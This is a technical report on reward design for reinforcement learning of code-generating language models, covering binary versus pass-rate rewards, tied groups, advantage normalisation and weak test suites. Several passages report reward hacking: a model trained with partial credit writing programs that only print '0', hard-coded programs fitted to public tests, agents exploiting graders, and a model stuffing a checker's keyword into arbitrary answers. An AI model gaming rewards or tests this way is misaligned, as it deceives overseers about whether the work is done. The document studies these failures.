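ReMCTS's solve rate was 6 to 7 points higher than best-of-32's, and it used 13% to 24% more tokens. But best-of-32 was a weak baseline. It did worse than a single sample because, without tests, it had to choose among its programs using unreliable evidence. Compared with a single sample, ReMCTS's solve rate was 2.6 points higher with the smaller model and 1.4 points lower with the larger one.

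On MBPP, systems that could use visible tests had only each problem's first assertion, so the pass rate was always 0 or 1. ReMCTS gives this result 60% of the weight in its reward and divides the rest between whether the program runs and an LLM review. Revising a single program worked better than ReMCTS.

| Model | ReMCTS | Single-program revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.24% | 81.97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.99% | 86.89% |
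| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.03% | 94.15% |

One would expect this if the score gives a tree search little guidance but the feedback text is still useful. A method that repeatedly revises one candidate puts the feedback in the next prompt and has no branches to choose between. However, the paper does not isolate the cause, and ReMCTS did better with all three models on HumanEval, whose visible tests come from examples in the prompt.

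The selection rule had few chances to matter in these experiments, because the search trees were small. ReMCTS trees averaged 3 to 12 programs, depending on the setting, and their deepest branches averaged only one or two revisions. In the runs with visible tests, ReMCTS beat a similar tree search without stored diagnoses by an average of 5.07 points. It is unclear which part of the design produced this gain. Removing the memory shared between branches lowered results by only about 1 point on average across twelve settings, and removing the memory of a branch's own failures had mixed effects.

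DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 98.78% of HumanEval with ReMCTS and visible tests, which leaves too few unsolved problems to compare search methods well on that benchmark. Harder contest problems would be more informative, but no published study appears to have used them to compare tree search with independent sampling when the strongest models of 2026 use the same number of tokens for each method.

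## How ties and partial credit affect reinforcement learning

In a search, a tie leaves the next choice to chance or to the model's own probabilities. In reinforcement learning, if every rollout in a group has the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. Partial credit, such as the pass rate, prevents many of these ties, but experiments have given mixed results on whether it also produces a better model.

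### When a whole group ties

As defined earlier, a rollout's GRPO advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and its RLOO advantage is its reward minus the average of the others. For a group of G rollouts, the training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σ A_i · ∇ log π(y_i)

Here A_i is the advantage of rollout i, π(y_i) is the probability that the model writes y_i, the program from that rollout, and ∇ log π(y_i) is the change in the parameters that raises log π(y_i) fastest. If all the rewards are 0, or all are 1, every advantage is 0 and so is the sum. The G rollouts on the problem then leave the model unchanged, even if one of the programs needs only a one-line correction.

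With a binary reward, how often such ties occur depends on the success rate p, the probability that a single rollout is correct. All G rollouts are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so a group ties with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 that tie | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 92% | 73% |
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
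| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Groups tie as often at a success rate of 98% as at 2%, because on easy problems all the samples in a group often score 1. Many groups can therefore tie even if the model is right half the time on average. If half of the problems had a success rate of 2% and the other half 98%, 72% of groups of 16 samples would tie.

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 contest problems. They found that 60% to 70% of groups typically tied under a binary reward, and that far fewer tied when the reward was the pass rate.

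The pass rate can help even with three tests, because one program with a different score is enough to break a tie. In the earlier example with three correlated tests, all the programs in a random group of 16 have the same pass rate 0.5% of the time, compared with 12% for a binary reward. The pass rate makes little difference if almost no program passes any test. If 98% of programs fail all three, at least 72% of groups tie under either reward.

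### Discarding tied groups

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (2025). It samples a group of rollouts for each problem, discards groups that are all right or all wrong, and draws more problems until the batch is full. Without this step, tied groups take up places in the batch but contribute nothing, which makes the update smaller and noisier. In a batch of 64 groups with a 2% success rate per rollout, only about 18 groups would contribute. *DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling reached the same performance in less time.

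The discarded rollouts still take computation. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many rollouts it takes on average to get both a correct and a wrong program for one problem:

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

Sampling one problem until it has both a success and a failure takes an average of 3 rollouts at a success rate of 50% and 50 at 2%. DAPO instead draws a whole group of rollouts for a problem and moves on to another problem if they tie. At a 2% success rate, this takes about as many rollouts, because only 28% of groups of 16 contain both a success and a failure, which works out to about 58 rollouts for each group kept.

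Dynamic sampling also requires more extra generation as the model improves, because the model solves more problems on every attempt. *MiMo* (2025), a report on Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter model, describes an attempt to remove these problems from the training data. This made training unstable, so the developers kept them in a separate pool and drew from it 10% of the time. In their tests, training without dynamic sampling ran 2.45 times as fast as with a simple version of it. They recovered most of that speed by starting new rollouts as soon as old ones finished. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, still recommends dynamic sampling as the one DAPO idea to adopt for mathematics, despite the extra generation.

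Dynamic sampling also changes which problems the model learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the method discards most groups for very hard and very easy problems, which concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. The paper instead proposes sampling more rollouts for hard problems. In the table above, going from 16 to 64 rollouts at a 2% success rate cuts the share of tied groups from 72% to 27%.

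*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises a different objection, that discarding tied groups teaches the model to avoid the wrong answers it has tried instead of strengthening the rare correct ones. On a hard problem, a correct program almost always shares its group with a wrong one, so the filter rarely removes it. With a 2% success rate and groups of 16, a wrong program is in a tied group 74% of the time, where its advantage is 0. Removing those zeros makes the average advantage of a wrong program about 3.8 times as large, but barely changes that of a correct one. However, the filter doesn't change the advantages inside a surviving group, which still add up to zero, so the imbalance appears only in averages that include the discarded groups.

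### Steering success rates towards 50%

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* that a group should have about as many correct rollouts as wrong ones, not just some of each. Their "pass rate" is the share of rollouts in a group that succeed, which this report calls the success rate. If k of N rollouts are correct, the group contains k(N − k) pairs of one correct and one wrong rollout. A group of eight has 7 such pairs if one rollout is correct and 16 if four are. The average squared RLOO advantage, k(N − k)/(N − 1)², also peaks when half the rollouts are correct. For a group of eight, it is 0.33 with four correct rollouts and 0.14 with one. The entropy of the reward and the probability that a group does not tie are also highest at a success rate of 50%.

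All four quantities measure how mixed the rewards are, so their agreement is not four separate arguments for 50%. One of them, the average squared advantage, also depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes this average 1 in every mixed group, whether one rollout is correct or four. Zhu and colleagues left out this division in their experiments.

Prefix Sampling starts with eight rollouts per problem and discards groups whose rollouts all tie. If only one or two rollouts succeed, it replays the beginning of a successful one and has the model continue from there in new rollouts. If six or seven succeed, it replays the beginning of a failed one, so the model has to recover from a bad start. A controller adjusts the length of the replayed part to bring the success rate close to 50%. The training step uses only the newly written part, so the model is not rewarded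 or penalized for the replayed text.

The main tests used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Qwen3-14B reached the baseline's best score after 170 training steps instead of 300, in about half the time. Its best score was 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for the baseline. Qwen3-32B needed 290 steps instead of 410.

In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model took 211 steps to reach its best training score with the baseline method, 131 with a replayed part of fixed length, and 110 with the controller. The fixed length took more steps than the controller even though it left more usable groups per step (85 compared with 80), which suggests that balance matters beyond avoiding ties. But the researchers did not repeat the training runs, so the difference between 110 and 131 steps could be due to chance.

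The baseline discarded tied groups without replacing them, so the results don't show whether Prefix Sampling is better than refilling the batch. Prefix Sampling also can't help if all eight rollouts fail, because it has no successful rollout whose beginning it can replay.

### What normalisation does to small differences

With a binary reward, the rewards of two rollouts are either equal or differ by 1. Partial credit allows smaller differences, which GRPO and RLOO treat very differently.

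Suppose one of 16 rollouts passes one of three tests and the rest pass none. The mean reward is 1/48, or 0.021, and the standard deviation is 0.081. The GRPO advantage of the rollout that passes a test is (0.333 − 0.021) / 0.081, or 3.87. If that rollout had passed all three tests, the mean and standard deviation would both be three times as large, and its advantage would still be 3.87. Its RLOO advantage would be 1/3 for passing one test and 1 for passing all three.

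| Rewards in the group | Rollout | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 1, fifteen at 0 | Reward 1 | 3.87 | 1.00 |
| | Reward 0 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| One at 1/3, fifteen at 0 | Reward 1/3 | 3.87 | 0.33 |
| | Reward 0 | −0.26 | −0.02 |
| One at 1, one at 1/3, fourteen at 0 | Reward 1 | 3.67 | 0.98 |
| | Reward 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| | Reward 0 | −0.33 | −0.09 |

Multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number doesn't change their GRPO advantages. A single rollout that does better than 15 tied ones gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, however small its lead. If 15 programs pass 50 of 100 tests and one passes 51, that program gets as large an advantage as the only correct program in a group of failures. It might have passed the extra test only because it happened to finish within the time limit on that run. *Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning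 models from the French company Mistral, similarly warns that partial rewards can be more sensitive to minor inconsistencies between implementations.

RLOO avoids this, but with the pass rate as the reward, it hardly discourages programs that are almost correct. Suppose 15 of 16 programs are correct and the other fails one test out of 100. The wrong program's RLOO advantage is −0.01 with the pass rate as the reward and −1 with a binary reward. Its GRPO advantage is −3.87 with either reward.

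In the group from the table with one correct and one partly correct program, a binary reward would give the partly correct one a GRPO advantage of −0.26. Partial credit raises this to 1.00. Training then makes a wrong program more likely even though the group contains a correct one, which is useful only if the wrong program brings the model closer to writing correct ones.

### The May 2026 study of pass-rate rewards

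Li and colleagues compared the two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, changing only the reward within each comparison. They trained three models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset and tested them on 403 others. Each run had 768 training steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. The model trained once on each batch of its own rollouts before generating the next.

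The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. The main setting is the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with GRPO.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
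| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the main setting, the model learned faster at first with the pass-rate reward, but the lead later disappeared. The early lead was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalisation amplifies partial passes while fully correct programs are still rare.

The final pass@1 scores were nearly equal except for Qwen3-4B, which did 2.2 points better with the binary reward. Pass@16 was about 2 points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four comparisons, but 2 points is only about eight of the 403 problems. In the main setting, the model trained with the binary reward solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate model did not, while the pass-rate model solved 8 that the binary model did not. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The results are good evidence that the pass-rate reward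 gave no large benefit, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

The two models also solved mostly the same training problems. Both solved 2,650, neither solved 774, and they differed on only 97. Partial credit did not make many more problems solvable.

Li and colleagues also tried two other forms of partial credit in the main setting. One gave harder tests more weight, based on how often three models passed them, and reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as using the binary reward throughout.

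### Why the extra scores did not help

Some pass rates in this study were still between 0 and 1, so the researchers examined whether the updates moved the model towards correct programs.

They took an early version of the model from a pass-rate run and chose problems for which none of its 16 rollouts was correct. In this situation, the binary reward gives no update, so partial credit should help most. For each of 392 such problems, a stronger model wrote a correct program to serve as a reference. The researchers applied one small training step using the 16 wrong programs, then measured the change in the log-probability of the reference:

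Δ = log π_after(reference) − log π_before(reference)

A positive Δ means the step made the correct program more likely. With the pass-rate reward, the values of Δ clustered near 0. When the researchers added a rewritten version of the reference to the group and gave it a reward of 1, the values were clearly more positive under both rewards.

This comparison favours the groups with the added program. The rewritten version has the same logic as the reference, so a step that makes one more likely should usually do the same for the other. A model can move towards a correct program that looks nothing like the reference, and Δ may not reflect this. The method measures only one step, while training combines hundreds of steps on many problems. Still, if partial passes reliably led towards correct programs, Δ should have been positive more often.

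To find out why the changes were so small, Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with one rollout at a time for 20 problems. In many groups, some rollouts made the reference more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled out.

Going by an LLM judge's labels, the best fundamentally wrong program had a higher pass rate than the best near miss in 116 of 318 problems. In 225 of the 392 problems, at least one fundamentally wrong program had a positive advantage while at least one near miss had a negative one, so training would reinforce the wrong program and discourage the near miss. The same would happen in the knapsack example if the greedy program passed one test and the dynamic programming one passed none.

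The figure of 225, or 57%, depends heavily on the judge. The share fell to 22% when the same judge had stricter instructions, and to 23% when GPT-5.4 judged with the original instructions. The share of problems in which a fundamentally wrong program had the highest pass rate was more stable, between 29% and 37% across all versions. In roughly two thirds of the problems, the best near miss scored at least as high as the best fundamentally wrong program, so the pass rate was still somewhat informative. The judge also counted correct but slow programs as fundamentally wrong if they exceeded the time limit, although such a program may be a useful step towards a faster one.

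All three models had 4 to 7 billion parameters, and the table gives no variation between repeated training runs. The researchers used the same training settings for both rewards, so the pass rate might have done better with settings tuned for it. The reward also came from complete test suites rather than two or three public tests. Smaller suites would give fewer distinct scores and reward some wrong programs as correct, so there is little reason to expect the pass rate to work better with them.

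### Correcting for easy tests

Other experiments also found that the plain pass rate did no better than a binary reward. When Mistral's developers tried it for *Magistral*, they discarded only a third as much data because of ties as with the binary reward. But after 250 steps, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than the one trained with the binary reward.

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the large number of easy tests. In 53% of their training problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that Qwen3-8B's programs passed each of them over 80% of the time. In one of their examples, a problem has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, for a pass rate of 82%, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones, for a pass rate of 50%. Even if each hard test has about 4.5 times the weight of an easy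 one, A still scores higher, because there are ten times as many easy tests.

VeRPO also divides each test's weight by the number of tests with a similar difficulty, which gives A a score of 0.14 and B a score of 0.41. Easy tests that every rollout passes don't affect the advantages, since they add the same amount to every reward. The correction matters when rollouts differ on many easy tests, for example because one program crashes on a common kind of input.

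VeRPO adds this weighted score to a binary reward for passing the whole suite. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen3-8B when it could make up to four attempts at each problem, with execution feedback after each one.

| Reward | Codeforces problems | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, with standard GRPO | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Plain pass rate | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| More weight for hard tests | 35.2% | 30.3% |
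| Hard tests and number of similar tests | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| VeRPO with only its binary part | 34.7% | 30.6% |
| Full VeRPO | 40.4% | 33.1% |

Full VeRPO beat standard GRPO by 8.8 points on the Codeforces problems. Its binary part alone gave a 3.1-point lead, and adding the weighted score, which gives partial credit, contributed the other 5.7 points. When the model had a single attempt, VeRPO's average lead across six benchmarks was only 1.3 points. VeRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Restoring it lowered the Codeforces result from 40.4% to 38.1%, which fits the concern that this division exaggerates small differences.

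MiMo's developers grouped tests by difficulty, an approach modelled on the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for completing subtasks. They estimated each test's difficulty from the share of programs, written by several models, that passed it. In the soft version of the reward, each group has a fixed number of points, divided equally among its tests. In the strict version, a program earns a group's points only if it passes every test in the group and in all easier groups. The MiMo report compares both versions with a reward that ignores difficulty, but only in a graph.

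Li and colleagues' weighted reward resembled the soft version, though they lacked the details to reproduce it exactly. They did not test the strict version, which could behave differently because a program that passes many scattered tests but fails one in the easiest group would receive no reward.

In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used another reward that depends on where a program first fails. The system runs the tests in order, and a program that passes the first k of n tests before failing gets a reward of (k/n)². With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 to the reward, while passing the tenth adds 0.19. They trained a version of Qwen3-4B to solve contest problems and to revise its own earlier programs, using three different rewards.

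| Training | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Binary reward | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear partial credit | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared partial credit | 70.4% | 61.6% |

These results conflict with those of Li and colleagues, since even linear partial credit beat the binary reward by 4 points or more. The length of training may explain the conflict. Fu and colleagues' binary run barely improved on the untrained model, so it may have needed more steps, and Li and colleagues also saw partial credit lead early in training. Fu and colleagues also used different training data, which included prompts that asked the model to repair a failed program. Neither paper tests these explanations.

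*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) combines partial credit with stronger tests. It reports gains of about 3 points over three other methods on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces problems. These gains come from the tests and the reward together.

The plain pass rate is also a weak reward in software engineering because many of the tests for a bug fix check existing behaviour, so they pass before the model has changed anything. *CodeLift* (2026) reports that training with the plain pass rate quickly collapsed on such tasks. A version of VeRPO's reward avoided the collapse but did no better than a binary reward, so its advantage on contest problems did not carry over. *CodeLift*'s own method, which also gives partial credit for tests, scored 35.8% to 36.2% late in training, compared with 30.4% to 35.0% for the binary reward.

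### When the model never succeeds

Partial credit helps most clearly on problems where the model's success rate is effectively zero. On these problems, a binary reward gives no update, dynamic sampling discards every group, and extra rollouts don't help.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created such problems with DELTA, a collection of artificial programming tasks. One family is based on Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured marks on a tape. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen the language in training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

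Training with a binary reward made no progress. With the pass rate as the reward, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, and fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test. The researchers then used the pass rate only as a warm-up before switching to the binary reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved nearly all of the test problems.

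In Li and colleagues' two-stage experiment, the warm-up made no difference, but their models could already solve many of the training problems, so the binary reward provided useful updates from the start. In the Manufactoria experiment, the warm-up produced the first correct programs, which the binary reward could then build on. All the problems in the Manufactoria family also require a similar strategy, so solving one can help with the rest. This may not be true of a varied set of contest problems.

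### Credit for programs that run

Some rewards give credit before a program passes any test. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used the following scale for the part of the reward that measures whether a program works:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0 |
| Valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints some output | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 · k/T |

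This scale separates many programs with the same pass rate. When the researchers tested existing models, about a quarter of failures came from programs that printed nothing, sometimes because they computed a value but didn't print it.

One experiment used a staged reward to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which usually estimates the expected reward with a separate model instead of comparing rollouts in a group. On 20 held-out problems, the share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45% before training to 60% in the best version, but fell to 15% and 25% in two others. One program from the best version passed at least one test, compared with none before training. The experiment cannot show that the staged reward helped, because it used so few problems and no version was trained on a binary reward for comparison.

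The scale also gives 0.6 to any program that prints something, even if the program has nothing to do with the problem. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment with a smaller reward of this kind, in which Qwen3-4B was trained to write Lua programs and received 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but printed the wrong answer. The model's reward from these partial scores grew faster than its reward from full passes. It often called its answer a draft and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0". The resulting models scored lower than a model from the same project trained without the partial reward.

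Partial credit is still used despite these results. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which trains teams of models, uses the share of tests passed as the team's reward. It also gives the model that writes the code a separate score, with 80% of the weight on the tests and 10% on each of two basic checks of the program.

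## What training on weak test suites teaches a model

A wrong program that passes every test gets a reward of 1 whether the reward is binary or the pass rate, so neither reward can make up for a weak test suite. During search, such a false pass leads the system to submit one wrong program but leaves the model unchanged. Training on a false pass makes the accepted program more likely, and because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, it can also make similar programs more likely on later problems.

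### A slow program that passes

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every node in a tree to the root, where each edge has a length. A slow program walks from each node to the root, adding the lengths on the way. A fast program starts at the root and finds each node's distance by adding one edge length to its parent's distance.

Both programs print the right answer, but the slow one's running time depends on the shape of the tree. In a tree of 100,000 nodes where each new node is attached to a random earlier one, a typical node is about a dozen edges from the root, and the slow program needs roughly 1.2 million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it needs about 5 billion steps and runs out of time. The slow program therefore passes a test suite that contains only small or random trees.

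Suppose a model in training writes eight programs for this problem. One is fast, three are slow, and four print wrong answers. With a binary reward, GRPO gives them these advantages:

| Program | Number in the group | Advantage with random trees only | Advantage with a long chain added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| Slow | 3 | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | −1.00 | −0.38 |

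If the tests use only random trees, the slow programs get three quarters of the positive advantage, and the fast program earns the same reward as each of them. If the ratio of slow to fast programs stays the same while wrong answers become rarer, the share of slow programs rises from three in eight towards three in four. Once all eight programs pass, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing more from this problem, though most of its programs are still too slow. One test with a long chain would have made the slow programs less likely from the start.

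LLMs often write programs that are too slow. He et al. found that 30.0% of the wrong programs written by three LLMs exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by humans.

### How researchers measure a test suite

A good test suite accepts correct programs and rejects wrong ones. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, measures both the share of correct programs that pass and the share of wrong programs that fail. To estimate these rates, researchers need programs they already know to be correct or wrong. *CodeContests+* (2025) used up to 100 accepted and 100 rejected submissions for each of 10,166 contest problems.

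*CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that the original CodeContests tests rejected 81.52% of wrong programs. The paper's improved suite rejected 90.89%, which roughly halves the number of false passes, but it accepted only 89.37% of correct programs. The *AetherCode* suite, which experts helped to write, reached 100% on both measures for the programs its developers had collected, though a new program could still expose a gap in the tests.

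In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues examined TACO, which averages 63.5 tests per problem, although about 40% of its problems have five or fewer. The original tests caught 89.3% of wrong programs, the best of the new suites caught 95.6%, and a reduced version with about 20 tests per problem caught 94.7%. The wrong programs came from LLMs prompted to imitate programmers of different skill levels, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for CodeContests, which used a different set.

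The table compares TACO and CodeContests with HardTests, a collection of 26,600 problems that He and colleagues assembled. They reported the share of accepted programs that are correct, rather than the share of wrong programs rejected, so the figures also depend on how often the model is right, as in the formula for false passes. Each figure is an average over four levels of difficulty.

| Programs written by | Suite | Accepted programs that are correct | Correct programs that are accepted |
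|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| | CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% |
| | HardTests | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 87.8% | 75.4% |
| | CodeContests | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| | HardTests | 93.2% | 96.5% |
| Humans | TACO | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| | CodeContests | 77.9% | 86.3% |
| | HardTests | 79.1% | 93.0% |

The difference is largest for a weak model on hard problems. On the hardest level, only 17.8% of the Qwen programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 55.9% of those that passed HardTests. For human programs, TACO did slightly better than HardTests on this measure. He et al. attribute the pattern to slow programs, which weaker programmers write more often and which small tests miss.

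### Training with weaker and stronger suites

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same set of about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests. Both runs used GRPO and a binary reward. They then tested both models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| TACO tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

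The stronger suite gave better results, but the gap in pass@1 is fewer than three problems out of 105. The pass@10 gap of eight problems is more convincing. The experiment also can't show that false passes caused the difference, because TACO's tests rejected 21% to 25% of correct LLM programs, while HardTests rejected only 4% to 8%. Training with HardTests may have gone better because more correct programs were rewarded.

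In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on its own programs, choosing one for each of 4,989 problems. Pass@1 was 36.00% after training on programs that passed HardTests, 34.00% after training on programs that failed, and 32.75% after training on programs chosen at random. If correctness were the main influence, the random choice should have landed between the other two, so much of the variation in pass@1 may be chance. Pass@10 did follow the expected order, at 60.00% for passing programs, 57.14% for random ones and 54.92% for failing ones.

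Ye and colleagues compared TACO's original tests with their own on four models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows pass@1 on LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Untrained | Original tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9% | 17.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.6% | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.9% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 15.9% | 18.7% | 20.1% |

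Training with the weaker tests produced most of the improvement. Training with the new tests added another 0.6 to 1.4 points. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, it also beat training with the weaker tests for all four models, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Because the results are consistent across models, the benefit is likely real but small. However, Ye and colleagues dropped some problems when they rebuilt the suites, so the two sets of training problems may not have been identical.

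The same researchers saw a larger effect with KodCode, a set of problems and tests written by LLMs. When they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random KodCode problems, rewards quickly rose to nearly 1, so rewards tied within most groups and the model barely changed. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 15.9% to 16.4%. Removing easy problems and those with few tests raised the score to 17.5%, and adding stronger tests raised it to 19.4%.

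Ye and colleagues blame false passes for the stalled training, but rewards also approach 1 when the model solves the problems correctly. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who developed the coding model DeepCoder in 2025, found KodCode too easy for their model. The increase from 17.5% to 19.4% is better evidence for the value of stronger tests, because the easy problems had already been removed.

### An experiment with almost no harm

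Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, isolated the effect of the test suite more carefully and found almost none. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP problems, basing the reward either on the original tests, about three per problem, or on the extra tests from MBPP+, about a hundred per problem. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

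The weak tests raised the average training reward by 8.37 points, but on 292 other problems the two versions differed by only 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Two other models of similar size also showed no large loss.

Training does not seem to have taught the model to exploit the weak tests. The share of false passes among rewarded programs barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, and it did not grow in a run twice as long. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. This fits the tree example, in which the reward gives slow programs no advantage over fast ones. The whole positive advantage goes to wrong programs only when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass.

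The stronger suite also had faults. Zhang checked all 2,821 false passes from the main model and confirmed a bug in only 48%. The rest failed the extra tests for other reasons, such as invalid inputs or tests that rejected correct code. These false rejections may have worsened the results of the version with the stronger suite and narrowed the gap between the two versions.

In a later analysis of the 47 held-out problems whose original tests were weak, the model trained on weak tests did 1.60 points worse. Five problems accounted for most of this gap, and without them the difference was no longer clearly above zero.

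### Programs fitted to the examples

A program can also pass a weak suite without attempting the problem. In "Kth Term", a program that prints 2 for input 6 and 5 for everything else passes both public tests but only 6 of the 32 private ones. It gets a reward of 1 on the public tests. On the private tests, it gets 0.19 if the reward is the pass rate and 0 if the reward is binary. Training on the private pass rate could still reinforce this program if the rest of its group did worse.

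DeepCoder's reward is 1 only if a program passes every sampled test within the time limit, with no partial credit for passing some of them. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this was meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only simple cases.

The rule works only if the suite includes tests whose answers are unavailable to the model. With only two public tests, the hard-coded program above would also get full reward under DeepCoder's rule. DeepCoder's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 53.0% to 60.6% during training on 24,000 problems, but this gain reflects the whole method and is not evidence for the reward rule in particular.

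Hard-coded answers seem to be rare in some settings. Zhang searched the false passes of all three small models and found no signs of hard-coding; the wrong programs looked like real attempts to solve the problems. Larger models working as agents exploit their graders more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites exploitation rates from 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models. Those rates come from tool-use tasks and include other kinds of exploitation, so they don't measure how often models hard-code answers to contest problems.

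### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can reject a correct program because the test's expected output is wrong or the problem has several valid answers. He et al. found that 25.4% of the problems in HardTests need a special function to compare outputs, for example because the order of a list does not matter. Comparing outputs as plain text would reject many correct programs for these problems.

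With a binary reward, a single test with a wrong expected output gives every correct program a reward of 0. Usually the whole group then gets 0 and the model learns nothing from it. But if a wrong program happens to match the faulty test and passes the rest, it gets the only positive advantage, and training makes the correct programs less likely. A pass-rate reward is less sensitive to faulty tests, since a correct program still gets 29/30 if one of 30 tests is faulty.

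Larger suites are also more likely to contain a faulty test. If each test has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of suites with 100 tests contain at least one faulty test. *CodeContests-O* reports that adding more tests to CodeContests caught more wrong programs but also rejected more correct ones. DeepCoder's developers kept only problems whose official solution passes every test. This removes most wrong expected outputs, but a suite can still reject a valid answer that differs from the expected one.

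### Which error harms training more

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the two errors together through

J = (share of correct programs accepted) − (share of wrong programs accepted)

The theory predicts that the model improves if J is positive, though more slowly than with perfect tests, learns nothing if J is 0, and gets worse if J is negative. For the *CodeContests-O* suite, J is 0.894 − 0.091, or 0.80. The formula gives both errors the same weight, but experiments on code generation suggest that false passes do slightly more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that, with J at 0.3, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

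In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and sometimes inverted all the test results for a group. Inverting 20% of groups lowered the average validation score by less than 1 point, which was smaller than the uncertainty. They note that their data can't show which error is worse. The experiment doesn't represent a weak suite, because its errors were random and partly cancel out over many steps, while a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time.

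In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on arithmetic, using checkers that made such consistent errors. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. When it accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one, almost every answer received a reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. Another checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. With one choice of word, accuracy fell almost to zero because the model learned to write answers with that word and arbitrary numbers.

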